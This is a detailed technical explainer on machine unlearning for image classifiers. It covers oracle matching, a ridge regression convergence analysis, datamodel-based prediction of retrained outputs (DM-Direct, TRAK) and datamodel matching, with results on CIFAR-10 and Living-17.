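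The main plots show set 5 on CIFAR-10 and the random set on Living-17. On both, oracle matching came close to the oracles on forget, retain and validation images and clearly outperformed the earlier fine-tuning methods. Training on the retain set scored well on retain and validation images but hardly changed predictions on the forget set. Several baselines did worse than leaving the original model unchanged.

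Oracle matching needed less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 14 of the 24 epochs. A partly retrained model was never trained on the forget set, so it scores poorly because it has not yet learned what the oracle learned from the retain set.

Counting images roughly reproduces the saving. If the forget set has 100 images, the retain sample has 2,000 and fine-tuning lasts eight epochs, the model processes 2,100 × 8 = 16,800 images. That is 1.4% of the 49,900 × 24, or about 1.2 million, processed in full retraining. Neither this figure nor the 5% includes the compute needed to obtain the oracle's outputs. A real oracle requires a full retraining, so the complete procedure would take longer than retraining alone.

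For these networks and forget sets, a short fine-tuning run can turn the original model into one that behaves much like the oracle. The earlier methods could also change every weight, and SCRUB trained on both forget and retain images. The main thing they lacked was a correct target for each image.

### Stability over time and across learning rates

To check for overshooting, Georgiev and colleagues repeated the image-by-image tracking that had exposed the problem in SCRUB. They marked an image as overshot if its final likelihood under the oracles' bell curve was more than 10% below its highest value. This happened to many forget images under SCRUB but to few under oracle matching.

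Different images still reached their targets at different speeds. But images that arrived early generally stayed there while the slower ones caught up, so a developer can train for long enough without having to find the right moment to stop. The paper's own plot shows a few cases of overshooting, so its statement at one point that there is "no risk of overshooting" is too strong. Some overshooting is expected because each update takes a finite step based on a small batch, and a step that helps the images in that batch can disturb others.

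Oracle matching also worked over a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB. For set 5, Georgiev and colleagues looked for learning rates that kept KLoM below 6 on forget, retain and validation images, and SCRUB's range spanned less than a factor of ten. That threshold is lenient, at about half the maximum score. They also used the 85th percentile of images instead of the usual 95th, because SCRUB's scores at higher percentiles were poor at every learning rate. A wide range matters most to a developer who has no oracles to tune against and has to reuse settings that worked on another forget set.

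### How many images need targets

The number of targets matters because a method without access to the true oracle has to predict each one separately. In the published version, Georgiev and colleagues tried retain samples equal to 1%, 4%, 20% and 80% of the training set. About 4%, or 2,000 images on CIFAR-10, was enough to bring the model close to the oracle on most retained images, including those outside the sample.

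So few are probably enough because removing 100 images out of 50,000 leaves most predictions almost unchanged. The original model already matches the oracle on the typical retained image, so the sample mainly has to keep the forget-set updates from disturbing that match. If so, a forget set that made up a large part of the training data might need a larger sample. The largest forget set here was 500 images, or 1,000 by the paper's other count, which is at most 2% of CIFAR-10.

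The share of forget images in the fine-tuning set also has to be high enough. As it rose, KLoM fell on the forget images that the model matched worst. The two requirements can conflict, because the algorithm includes each forget image only once per epoch, so every added retain image lowers their share. With 100 forget images, a retain sample of 2,000 gives a forget share of 4.8%, and a sample of 40,000 gives 0.25%. For the forget sets with only 10 images, even a sample of 2,000 gives just 0.5%. Repeating the forget images within each epoch would be a simple fix, but the published algorithm does not do this.

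### The error that remains on retained images

After oracle matching, the model's outputs still differ from the oracle's on some images, especially in the retain set, even though the original model and the oracle both trained on that set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reverses the overfitting from the original training.

An overfit network has learned its particular training images more closely than the general categories, so it is far more confident on those images than on new ones of the same kind. The original model and the oracle both have this extra confidence on retained images, which depends on fine adjustments of the weights built up over 24 or 25 epochs. Fine-tuning to match the oracle on a small sample can disturb those adjustments, and retained images outside the sample have no targets to restore the model's confidence on them. The unlearned model's confidence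 on those images would then move slightly toward its level on unseen images, while the oracle's would stay high.

For the published version, Georgiev and colleagues tested this explanation on Living-17, where overfitting was more severe. They had trained all their models without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping images so that the network never sees exactly the same picture twice. Most major earlier studies of unlearning in neural networks had also left it out. For the test, the team trained new models and new oracles with augmentation and ran oracle matching without retuning its settings. The 95th percentile of KLoM on the retain set fell from 2.88 to 0.62.

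That is a large drop from a single change, and it fits the explanation well. The result isn't conclusive, because augmentation also changes other aspects of the trained models and the test covered only one dataset. Developers normally use augmentation for image classifiers, so the main results may overstate the error in practice. Georgiev and colleagues also suggest looking for a better way to choose the retain sample than random sampling.

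### Relation to knowledge distillation

Oracle matching closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Developers often use distillation to compress a large model, or several models, into a smaller one. In oracle matching, the oracle is the teacher and the original model is the student.

Oracle matching differs from ordinary distillation mainly in its starting point. In ordinary distillation, the student often starts with random weights and must learn everything from the teacher, which takes a lot of data and many steps. In oracle matching, the student has already trained on the full dataset and its outputs match the teacher's almost everywhere, so it needs only a small correction. Georgiev and colleagues treat the two separately for this reason, but expect methods from distillation research to help make matching more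 stable.

The starting point also affects what the student may retain about the forget set. A student with random weights can learn about the forget set only through the teacher, which never saw it. In oracle matching, the student starts with weights trained on data that included the forget set, and the loss depends only on its outputs on the fine-tuning images. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares the two cases in small language models. It distills an oracle into a randomly initialized model and into a pretrained one, then tests each by relearning.

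## Why targets speed up forgetting in linear regression

In a deep network, training on the retain set alone does not lead to the oracle, so oracle matching might perform better only because it avoids the missing targets problem. Georgiev and colleagues therefore also analysed ridge regression to see whether the oracle's outputs still help when training on the retain set is certain to reach the oracle.

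Linear regression predicts a number from an input x by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, written θ·x. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimize

Σ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of example i and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The analysis assumes more features than training examples, because large networks usually have more weights than examples. Without the penalty, many different weight vectors would then fit the data perfectly. With it, the objective has exactly one minimum. The minimum for the retain set is the oracle, θ*, and gradient descent with a small enough fixed step reaches it from any starting point. Nobody needs unlearning for ridge regression, since a formula gives the oracle's weights directly. It is useful here because we can calculate every step of each method.

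### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the retain set is the single point (1, 0) and the forget set is the single point (0, 1). Both labels are 1, and λ is 0.1. The first weight affects only the retained point and the second only the forgotten one, so we call them the retain weight and the forget weight. The forget weight equals the model's prediction for the forgotten point.

Training on both points gives each weight the value 1/1.1, or 0.909. Without the forgotten point, only the penalty acts on the forget weight, and it pulls that weight to 0. Unlearning therefore has to bring the forget weight from 0.909 to 0 and leave the retain weight alone. With a step size η of 0.4, three methods do the following:

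- Descent on the retain-set objective multiplies the forget weight by 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.92 at each step, because the penalty is the only term that involves it.
- Oracle matching multiplies the forget weight by 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 at each step, because the oracle predicts 0 for the forgotten point.
- Descent plus ascent adds a step that raises the loss on the forgotten point. The forget weight w becomes 1.72w − 0.8.

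| Step | Retain-set descent | Oracle matching | Descent plus ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.836 | 0.182 | 0.764 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.001 | −0.657 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.000 | −1.930 |

Oracle matching brings the forget weight below 0.01 in 3 steps, while retain-set descent takes 55. Descent plus ascent starts in the right direction, passes close to the target at step 3 and then diverges. Multiplying the ascent step by 0.01 makes the procedure converge, but to −0.11 instead of the target.

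In this convex problem, a developer could tell when to stop because the gradient of the retain-set objective is zero only at the oracle. Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious way to use that signal in a deep network. Ascent can be unsafe even in a convex problem. *Ascent Fails to Forget* analyses logistic regression with a ridge penalty and finds that, when forgotten and retained data are correlated, combining descent with ascent can converge to a point further from the oracle than the original model was.

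### Directions inside and outside the retained data

The first theorem in the paper generalizes the example to any dataset, for full-batch training, in which every step uses all the relevant data. Let X be the matrix whose rows are all the training inputs, X_R the same for the retained inputs, and θ_full the original model's weights. After t steps, the remaining error θₜ − θ* is

- (I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI))ᵗ (θ_full − θ*) for retain-set descent, and
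- (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*) for oracle matching,

where I is the identity matrix. Both objectives are exactly quadratic, so every step multiplies the error by the same matrix.

Such a matrix acts separately along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Each direction has an eigenvalue s, which is larger when the inputs extend further along it. Each step of retain-set descent multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − 2η(s + λ), with s calculated from the retained inputs. In directions perpendicular to every retained input, s = 0, so the factor is 1 − 2ηλ and only the penalty reduces the error. Oracle matching's factor is 1 − 2ηs, with s calculated from all the inputs, so s is positive even in the directions that only the forgotten inputs contribute.

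Those directions contain most of the change unlearning has to make. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves this for the limiting case in which a linear model fits its data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Removing data then changes the weights only in directions outside the span of the retained inputs. A small ridge penalty gives nearly the same result.

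Retain-set descent also works only because of the penalty. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, studied linear regression without a penalty and proved that fine-tuning on retained data returns exactly the original model. Block and colleagues point out that ascent can't start either, because a model that fits every example perfectly has a loss gradient of zero on each one. Oracle matching still changes the model, because its gradient depends on how far the model's outputs are from the oracle's, not from the labels.

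Oracle matching has no penalty in its objective, so it cannot reduce error in any direction outside the span of the full data. It converges anyway because there is no error in those directions. At the minimum of the ridge objective the gradient is zero, which rearranges to

λθ = Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The weights are therefore a linear combination of the training inputs, using all of them for the original model and only the retained ones for the oracle. So the difference between the two models' weights lies within the span of the full data, where every eigenvalue is positive. The argument depends on starting from the original model, because starting from random weights would leave some error outside the span that oracle matching would never remove.

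### The simulation

Georgiev and colleagues also ran the methods on 100 synthetic data points, each with 400 features drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and a label made from a hidden weight vector plus noise. They removed five random points and tracked how far each method's weights were from the oracle's, as a fraction of the starting distance.

With full-batch updates and λ = 4, oracle matching converged much faster than retain-set descent. Unlike descent, it uses the oracle's outputs instead of labels and includes the forgotten points. To separate the effects of these differences, the team also ran oracle matching on the retained points alone, which made almost no progress. About 24% of the squared length of the forgotten inputs lay inside the span of the retained ones, but less than 0.01% of the required change did. In the two-dimensional example, matching on the retained point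 alone would not change the model at all, because the original model and the oracle already agree there.

Including the forgotten points was necessary but not sufficient. Descent plus ascent includes them too, and it approached the oracle quickly before diverging.

With λ = 400, full-batch descent was slightly faster than oracle matching. The theorem explains why. For Gaussian data of this size, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX should lie between roughly 100 and 900. At a step size of 0.0006, oracle matching then multiplies the error in its slowest direction by about 0.88 per step. Outside the retained span, full-batch descent multiplies the error by 0.995 per step when λ is 4 and by 0.52 when λ is 400. But 400 is an unusually strong penalty, a hundred times the value that gives the best expected predictions given how the team generated the labels. A second simulation, with features of very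 unequal variance, showed the same patterns.

### Random batches and gradient disagreement

Developers train large models on small random batches, and here the advantage of oracle matching is greater. The paper's second theorem compares the expected squared distance from the oracle, relative to the start, when each step uses one random example. For some constants,

- under oracle matching it is at most a constant times (1 − γη)ᵗ, where γ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by the number of examples, and
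- under retain-set descent it is at least a constant times 1/t².

Cutting the squared error by another factor of 100 takes a fixed number of extra steps under oracle matching, but multiplies the minimum number of steps by ten under stochastic descent.

The difference comes from what the paper calls gradient disagreement, the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients at the solution. Adding a retained point to the earlier example gives a retain set of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with (0, 0, 1) as the forgotten point. The oracle's weights are 0.909, 0.909 and 0. If each retained point carries half the penalty, the gradient at those weights is (−0.091, 0.091, 0) for the first point and (0.091, −0.091, 0) for the second. These average to zero, but a stochastic step uses only one of them. A step on (1, 0, 0) with η = 0.4 would move a model from the oracle's weights to 0.945, 0.873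 and 0, because the penalty shrinks every weight at every step while each example restores only its own.

In oracle matching, the oracle meets all the targets at once, so every example's gradient is zero there. Each target is an equation for the weights. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that stochastic descent on a system of such equations is essentially the randomized Kaczmarz method, which repeatedly picks an equation at random and adjusts the weights to satisfy it. Its expected error shrinks exponentially. The paper's own proof uses a bound from Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). With a fixed step, the bound is the sum of an exponentially shrinking term and a term proportional to the disagreement, which is zero for oracle matching.

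For retain-set descent, Georgiev and colleagues prove that the expected squared error always exceeds η²σ²/2, where η is the step size and σ² is the disagreement. A larger step size reduces the initial error faster but raises this lower bound. The best fixed step size for a run of t steps shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the bound shrinks as about 1/t². If the step size stays the same for longer runs, the error eventually stops improving.

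The theorem requires a fixed step below 2/(5(β + λ)), where β is an upper limit on the squared length of any input, and inputs that point in more than one direction. The paper states the second requirement for the full data, but the proof needs it for the retained inputs, since a single retained point has no other example to conflict with. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-dimensional example, both because it has only one retained point and because its step of 0.4 exceeds the limit of 0.36.

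Other oracle-free methods can do better than the fixed-step method in the theorem. Shrinking the step over time removes the floor, but the guarantee for such a schedule in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) is only that the excess loss falls at about 1/t. Variance-reduced methods such as SVRG converge exponentially on this kind of problem, but they need occasional passes through all the data. The exponential gap is therefore between oracle matching and plain stochastic descent.

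A later paper, *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026), gives further evidence that forgotten points help. The original model minimizes the loss on all the data, so the total gradients of the retain and forget sets cancel there. A few forgotten examples can therefore be used to estimate the retain set's gradient at the starting point with little computation, which makes the later steps less noisy. For strongly convex losses and a low enough required error, the paper proves that its variance-reduced method, which uses no oracle, is faster than any first-order (ε, δ)-unlearning method that ignores the forget set.

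In the simulation with batches of five, stochastic oracle matching beat stochastic descent at both penalties. The strong penalty no longer helped descent because it required a learning rate about 100 times smaller than the weak penalty. Higher learning rates reduced the error outside the span of the retained inputs but increased the error inside it, where the penalty kept shrinking weights that the current batch did not restore.

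### What changes in a deep network

The theorems compare how quickly methods reach the oracle, so they do not describe deep networks, where retain-set descent does not reach it at all. A ridge model depends only on which data it was trained on, whereas a model trained in stages also depends on the order of the stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that this order affects the result of gradient ascent even in linear regression.

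The convergence proof for oracle matching relies on the span of the examples' output gradients staying fixed. In a linear model, the span is fixed because the gradient of an example's output with respect to the weights is the example's input. In a deep network, these gradients change as the weights change, so the proof does not apply.

The linear analysis also uses targets for all the training points. If a developer used only the forget set and one small, fixed sample of retained points, the weights could change only within the span of those points, and part of the required change might lie outside it. The theory therefore doesn't explain why targets for 4% of CIFAR-10 were enough, although drawing a new retain sample each epoch, as the algorithm does, would help in the linear case too.

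All the targets in this analysis come from a true oracle. With more features than examples, some set of weights can fit almost any list of targets exactly. Wrong targets would therefore also leave the gradient disagreement at zero, and oracle matching would still converge exponentially, but to the wrong model. In the two-dimensional example, a predicted target of 0.1 for the forgotten point would bring the forget weight to 0.1 as quickly as the true target brings it to 0.

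## Predicting the retrained model's outputs with datamodels

Oracle matching copies whatever targets it receives, so a developer without an oracle needs good predictions of the oracle's outputs. Predictive data attribution estimates how a model's outputs would change if its training set were different, without training a model on the new set. *MAGIC* (2025) defines a predictive data attribution as an explicit function that takes a choice of training data and predicts the result of training a model on it and evaluating that model. Georgiev and colleagues use a simple function of this kind, the datamodel, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022).

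### Fitting a linear datamodel

A datamodel predicts a model's output on one fixed input, such as a particular photograph of a dog. It takes no account of what the training images look like. All it receives is a list of which ones were present, which for CIFAR-10 is a string of 50,000 ones and zeros. A linear datamodel has a constant β₀ and one weight βᵢ for each training example, and its prediction is

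β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over all the examples that were present.

To find the weights, a developer

1. draws a random half of the training set,
2. trains a model on that half from scratch,
3. records the model's output on the photograph, and
4. after many repetitions, runs a regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the lists of examples present.

The regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ · Σ|βᵢ|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training images affect any one prediction. Without the penalty, Ilyas and colleagues got worse predictions from 300,000 trained models than from 10,000 with a well-chosen λ.

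Those 300,000 models were small ResNet-9 networks, each of which took about 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10. The same models can be reused for every input, because a trained model can be run on another photograph almost instantly and only the regression has to be redone.

The recorded output was a margin, here the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. Every model got the same result, right or wrong, on over 30% of the test images, so recording only correctness would have left nothing to fit for those images. Georgiev and colleagues fit a separate datamodel to each logit instead of the margin, because oracle matching needs a target for every class. They trained 20,000 models on random halves of the training set. With 100 forget images and a retain sample of 2,000, they needed 21,000 regressions, one for each logit of each image, all using the same set of models.

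On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and true margins was above 0.99, with each true margin averaged over 100 models. Pooling many images raises this correlation because some images have high margins whichever half the model trains on. However, the relationship also held within the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

In another test, which is closer to unlearning, they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, retrained 20 times and compared the average change in margin with the prediction. They chose the images in several ways, such as taking those with the largest weights or those that a network represents most similarly to the test image. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, the predictions became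 more scattered but the correlation stayed high.

### DM-Direct

The datamodel's prediction for the oracle is β₀ plus the weights of all the retained examples. With S, R and F again standing for the training, retain and forget sets, this can be rearranged as

β₀ + Σ_R βᵢ = (β₀ + Σ_S βᵢ) − Σ_F βᵢ.

The part in brackets is a prediction of the original model's output, which a developer can measure instead of predicting. DM-Direct uses the measured value:

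predicted oracle output = original model's output − Σ_F βᵢ.

For a forget set of 100 images, the formula uses only 100 of the 50,000 weights, so errors in β₀ and in the retained examples' weights no longer affect its result.

Suppose the forget set consists of three photographs of the same dog, and the original model's margin on one of them is 6.0. In that photograph's datamodel, the photograph itself has a weight of 2.5, and the other two have weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The predicted margin after retraining without all three is 6.0 − (2.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 2.3. With the margin used for KLoM, the model's confidence would fall from 99.8% to 91%.

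Weights can also be negative. Ilyas and colleagues found that the most negative ones usually belong to similar-looking images from other classes. If the forget set also contained a photograph of a cat in the same pose, with a weight of −0.5, the predicted margin would be 2.8. DM-Direct can therefore set an image's target above its current output when forgetting a confusing example should help the model.

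DM-Direct subtracts the same amount from a given logit in every original model, so the predictions vary between training runs exactly as much as the original outputs do. Oracles might vary more on an unusual image they have never seen, in which case the predictions would vary too little even if their average were right. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem on CIFAR-10. Georgiev and colleagues plotted predicted and true margins for random images from the forget and retain sets, and the two histograms matched closely. KLoM was also low for almost all images.

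### Influence between examples

The largest weight in a training image's datamodel is usually its own, known as its memorization score. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether these scores alone were enough. In the example above, using only the photograph's own weight gives 6.0 − 2.5 = 3.5, or 97% confidence instead of 91%.

For a random forget set, leaving out the other weights made no difference, because two random images out of 50,000 rarely affect each other. For a coherent set, it made the predictions worse, especially for the images with the highest KLoM scores. Multiplying all the memorization scores by a constant did not make up for the missing weights, because different images need different factors. The dog photograph would need a factor of 1.48, while an image with no close relatives in the forget set would need a factor of 1.

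Memorization scores also predict no change for any retained image, because a retained image's own weight is never subtracted. Gradient ascent with a retain loss is based on the same assumption, that forgetting should not change the model's outputs on retained images.

Multiplying all the datamodel weights by about 0.9 gave slightly better results than using them unchanged, which suggests that the original weights slightly overstate the effect of removing data. In the example, the prediction becomes 6.0 − 0.9 × 3.7 = 2.67. About the same factor worked for random and coherent forget sets, so a developer could measure it once on a practice forget set and reuse it.

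### Why a linear function can work

Training a deep network is highly non-linear, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged having "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to describe its results. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gave a partial explanation of why one can. It wrote the model's output as the sum of a constant, an average effect for each training example, and interactions within pairs, triples and larger groups, which is possible for any function of the examples present. It proved that, without a regularization penalty, the best linear datamodel's weights equal the average individual effects, and its mean squared error is the combined size of all the interactions.

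In a hypothetical example, two training images are near-duplicates, so training on either one has almost the same effect on the model as training on both. If each image appears in half of the random training sets, the best weight for each is 2.5 and β₀ is 0.75.

| Images present | True margin | Linear datamodel |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.75 |
| only the first | 4 | 3.25 |
| only the second | 4 | 3.25 |
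| both | 5 | 5.75 |

The weight of 2.5 is an average, since adding one image raises the margin by 4 if the other is absent and by 1 if it is present. When the forget set contains both images, DM-Direct correctly predicts 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. When it contains only one, DM-Direct predicts 2.5, although the true margin is 4. The datamodel overstates the drop in margin because the near-duplicate was missing from half of the random training sets but is present in the actual retain set. The same effect might explain why a factor of 0.9 helps, although the sparsity penalty works in the opposite direction by shrinking the weights.

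A linear datamodel is accurate only if interactions between training examples are small, and Saunshi and colleagues argue that they usually are. If two largely different random training sets give nearly the same output, the output cannot depend much on particular combinations of examples. They prove a bound on the size of interactions. Suppose the two sets overlap slightly more than they would by chance (a correlation of 0.05), and the average product of their outputs is 95% of the output's average square. Interactions can then account for at most about 5% of that average square. They estimated that interactions account for less than 10% for almost half of 1,000 test examples.

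This is weaker support for unlearning than it might seem, because the average square includes the constant part of the output. An image whose margin is always near 8 gets a good score even if the datamodel explains none of the margin's small variations, but unlearning requires predicting how the margin changes when training data is removed. Saunshi and colleagues also found that the fit was much worse for images near the boundary between two classes. Part of that pattern probably comes from the measure, since a margin that averages zero has no large constant to make the interactions look small.

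### When the weights do not add up

Adding weights fails badly when an output depends on a threshold. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly only if its training set contains at least 11 of 21 similar images. The recorded output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the random training sets keep 90% of the data, a single image changes the output only when exactly 10 of the other 20 are present, which happens about 6 times in a million. The 21 weights add up to about 0.00014, but removing all 21 images would lower the output from 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, when the random sets keep more than half the data, the true effect of removing a group can be exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects.

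With random halves, the error goes the other way. Each weight is about 0.18 and the 21 weights add up to 3.7, far more than the output can fall. The fraction of data kept therefore affects which influences a datamodel detects. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. If the random sets are large, enough similar planes always remain, so none of them gets much weight even if together they matter a lot. Smaller sets sometimes leave out most of the group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. But small sets make it harder to find the few images that an unusual photograph depends on. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with linear regression that datamodels fitted with small fractions better predict the effect of removing large groups, while those fitted with large fractions are better for small groups.

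Recording margins instead of probabilities or right and wrong answers can avoid the threshold problem. Suppose the probability p of the correct class follows an S-shaped logistic curve as more of the 21 images are present. Near 1 the curve flattens, so removing one image from the full set hardly changes the probability. The margin ln(p / (1 − p)) rises linearly, so each image has the same effect however many others are present, and the weights add up exactly. Saunshi and colleagues based this curve on earlier evidence that a network classifies some images correctly only after training on enough closely related ones. The curve explains why margins could work better, but real networks may not follow it.

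Their general bound is too loose to be useful for a whole forget set. When datamodels are fitted on random halves of the training set, the bound grows by a factor of √2 for every example removed, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 examples. The best evidence that adding up the weights predicts the effect of removing a group well enough therefore comes from the experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of images and retrained.

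### Accuracy and the number of trained models

The usual measure of a datamodel's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK*. For one input, an evaluator trains models on random subsets of the data and adds up the datamodel's weights for the examples in each subset. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the models' true outputs, averaged over many inputs. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the data, five models per half and 2,000 test inputs.

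For example, suppose four subsets have true margins of 1.2, 2.0, 2.9 and 3.5, and the predictions are 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.4. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8, even though every prediction is less than half the true value. LDS therefore can't detect the kind of error that the factor of 0.9 corrects, which matters because a target for unlearning has to be the right size.

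Georgiev and colleagues fitted datamodels using 1,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 trained models. LDS kept rising with more models, while the KLoM scores of DM-Direct's predictions, averaged over several forget sets, began to level off. They hypothesize that the scores diverge because LDS measures accuracy on random halves of the training data, like those used to fit the datamodels, whereas unlearning removes a small and often coherent set of examples from the full data. If so, adding models would mostly improve predictions that unlearning doesn't need.

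They did not test this hypothesis separately, and KLoM itself may be part of the reason. Outputs vary between training runs, so once the prediction errors are much smaller than that variation, reducing them further hardly changes the score.

In either case, a developer can save a lot of computation. At 17 seconds per model, training 40,000 models takes about 189 hours on one graphics processor, while training 1,000 takes less than five hours. A regression with 1,000 outputs and 50,000 unknown weights can work only because most of the weights are close to zero. Saunshi and colleagues note that the number of models needed then grows with the number of weights that are not close to zero, and only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

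LDS is also weak evidence about whether a linear datamodel is the right choice. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two datamodels with very different joint effects can have identical individual scores, and therefore identical LDS. It finds that summing individual scores can discard information that non-linear datamodels capture. Non-linear datamodels might give better targets for coherent forget sets, where interactions are most likely, but Georgiev and colleagues tested only linear ones.

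### TRAK, a cheaper estimator

Even 1,000 training runs are too many for a large model. TRAK, from the same paper as LDS, estimates the weights from the gradients of a few trained models instead of from thousands of retrained ones. It has five steps:

1. **Linearize the model.** Near its final weights, a network behaves roughly like a linear function of those weights. In this approximation, each example's input is its gradient, a list of how much the output on that example would change if each weight changed slightly.
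2. **Shorten the gradients.** A gradient has one entry per weight, often millions. Multiplying it by a random matrix reduces it to a few thousand entries while approximately preserving how similar any two gradients are.
3. **Estimate the influences.** The network has now become a logistic regression, and statisticians have long had a formula for how removing one example changes such a model.
4. **Average over models.** Repeating the calculation with several trained models reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, can replace some of the separate models.
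5. **Remove small scores.** TRAK sets scores below a threshold to zero and moves the rest towards zero by the same amount.

For a single model, the score of training example i for an input z is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ),

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the input and the training example, Φ is the matrix of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i. A training example scores high if its gradient resembles the input's and the model is still unsure of its answer. The inverse matrix reduces the score for similarities that many training examples share.

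Park and colleagues report that TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels fitted by regression, with over 100 times less computation on average. Regression still scored best when they put no limit on computation. Georgiev and colleagues used TRAK with 300 checkpoints, which took about a thousandth of the computation of their regression, and found that the resulting targets led to less accurate unlearning.

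### Why DM-Direct may not be enough

DM-Direct corrects a model's outputs but leaves its weights unchanged. A developer could use it as an unlearning method by running the original model and subtracting the forget set's influence from each output. That wouldn't satisfy a privacy rule that requires deleting the original model, because the developer needs that model to produce the outputs. It also wouldn't work for a model that others download or fine-tune, since they would receive the original weights.

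Every new input also needs its own datamodel. Correcting a CIFAR-10 classifier's output on a new photograph by regression requires running all 20,000 models on that photograph and then fitting ten regressions. The developer would have to store all those models, whereas fitting datamodels for a fixed set of images requires only the models' recorded outputs. TRAK avoids the 20,000 models but still computes gradients for each new input. Fine-tuning needs datamodel predictions only for the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, and the fine-tuned model can then answer new inputs without a datamodel.

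## Datamodel matching: the full procedure, its results and its cost

Datamodel matching (DMM) is oracle matching with DM-Direct's predictions as the targets. A developer prepares the datamodels before any deletion request arrives. When one arrives, the developer uses the datamodels to predict what a retrained model would output on about two thousand images, then fine-tunes the existing model until its outputs match those predictions.

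### One deletion request from start to finish

Take a CIFAR-10 classifier and a request to delete 100 similar photographs of dogs. With the settings that Georgiev and colleagues used, the developer does three things in advance:

1. Train 20,000 models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. Run each model on all 50,000 training images and store its ten logits for each image. This comes to ten billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.
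3. Fit a datamodel to each logit of each image, which takes 500,000 regressions. The developer could instead wait and fit only the ones a request needs.

The request itself then takes five steps:

1. Draw 2,000 images at random from the retain set and add the 100 forget images.
2. Run the original model on these 2,100 images, which gives 21,000 logits.
3. From each logit, subtract the weights of the 100 forget images in that logit's datamodel. The results are the targets.
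4. Fine-tune the original model toward the targets with the squared-error loss from oracle matching.
5. Replace the original model with the fine-tuned one.

Oracle matching draws a new retain sample for every epoch, but DMM uses the same sample throughout. Over eight epochs, new samples would include about 14,000 different retained images and require about 140,000 datamodels instead of 21,000. But with a fixed sample, most retained images never have a target, and in linear regression this can make part of the required change impossible.

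Some traces of the dogs remain after the developer deletes the original model in step 5. Each photograph was in the training set of about half of the 20,000 models, and the datamodel weights record how its presence changed their outputs. The developer can delete those models after storing their logits, but has to keep either the logits or the weights for the next request, which a strict privacy rule might not allow.

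### Results on image classifiers

Georgiev and colleagues give their KLoM comparison only as plots of score against compute, so small differences between methods are hard to judge. They plot all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets and all three from Living-17. In the two main plots, where the forget sets are 100 similar CIFAR-10 images and 500 random Living-17 images, DMM did about as well as matching a true oracle. It outperformed gradient ascent, retain-set descent, SCRUB and partial retraining at the same fine-tuning budget. The errors in the predicted targets and the fixed retain sample therefore did little harm on these forget sets. The remaining mismatch was in the worst-matched retain and validation images, and it was largest on the retain set, as with true oracle matching.

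Retain-set descent again barely changed the model's outputs on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that heavier weight decay, a penalty on large weights, might help. That would fit their analysis of ridge regression, where only the penalty made this method move the weights in the directions that mattered.

Several baselines again did worse overall than the unchanged original model, which is already close to the oracle on validation images. For example, if the original model scores 9 on the forget set and 1 on each of the other two sets, it averages 3.7. A method that lowers the forget score to 6 but raises the other two to 4 averages 4.7, which is worse, even though it has forgotten more.

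The table gives the exact accuracy of each method's models on CIFAR-10, meaning the percentage of images they classified correctly, for the set of 100 similar images (set 5) and for the worst and best of the nine forget sets. Georgiev and colleagues chose each method's settings by its KLoM score on the forget set.

| Method | Set 5 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 88.51 | 88.25 | 88.53 |
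| DMM | 89.86 | 89.46 | 89.93 |
| DM-Direct | 89.93 | 89.86 | 90.03 |
| Retain-set descent | 88.48 | 88.44 | 88.49 |
| SCRUB | 81.99 | 81.62 | 88.36 |
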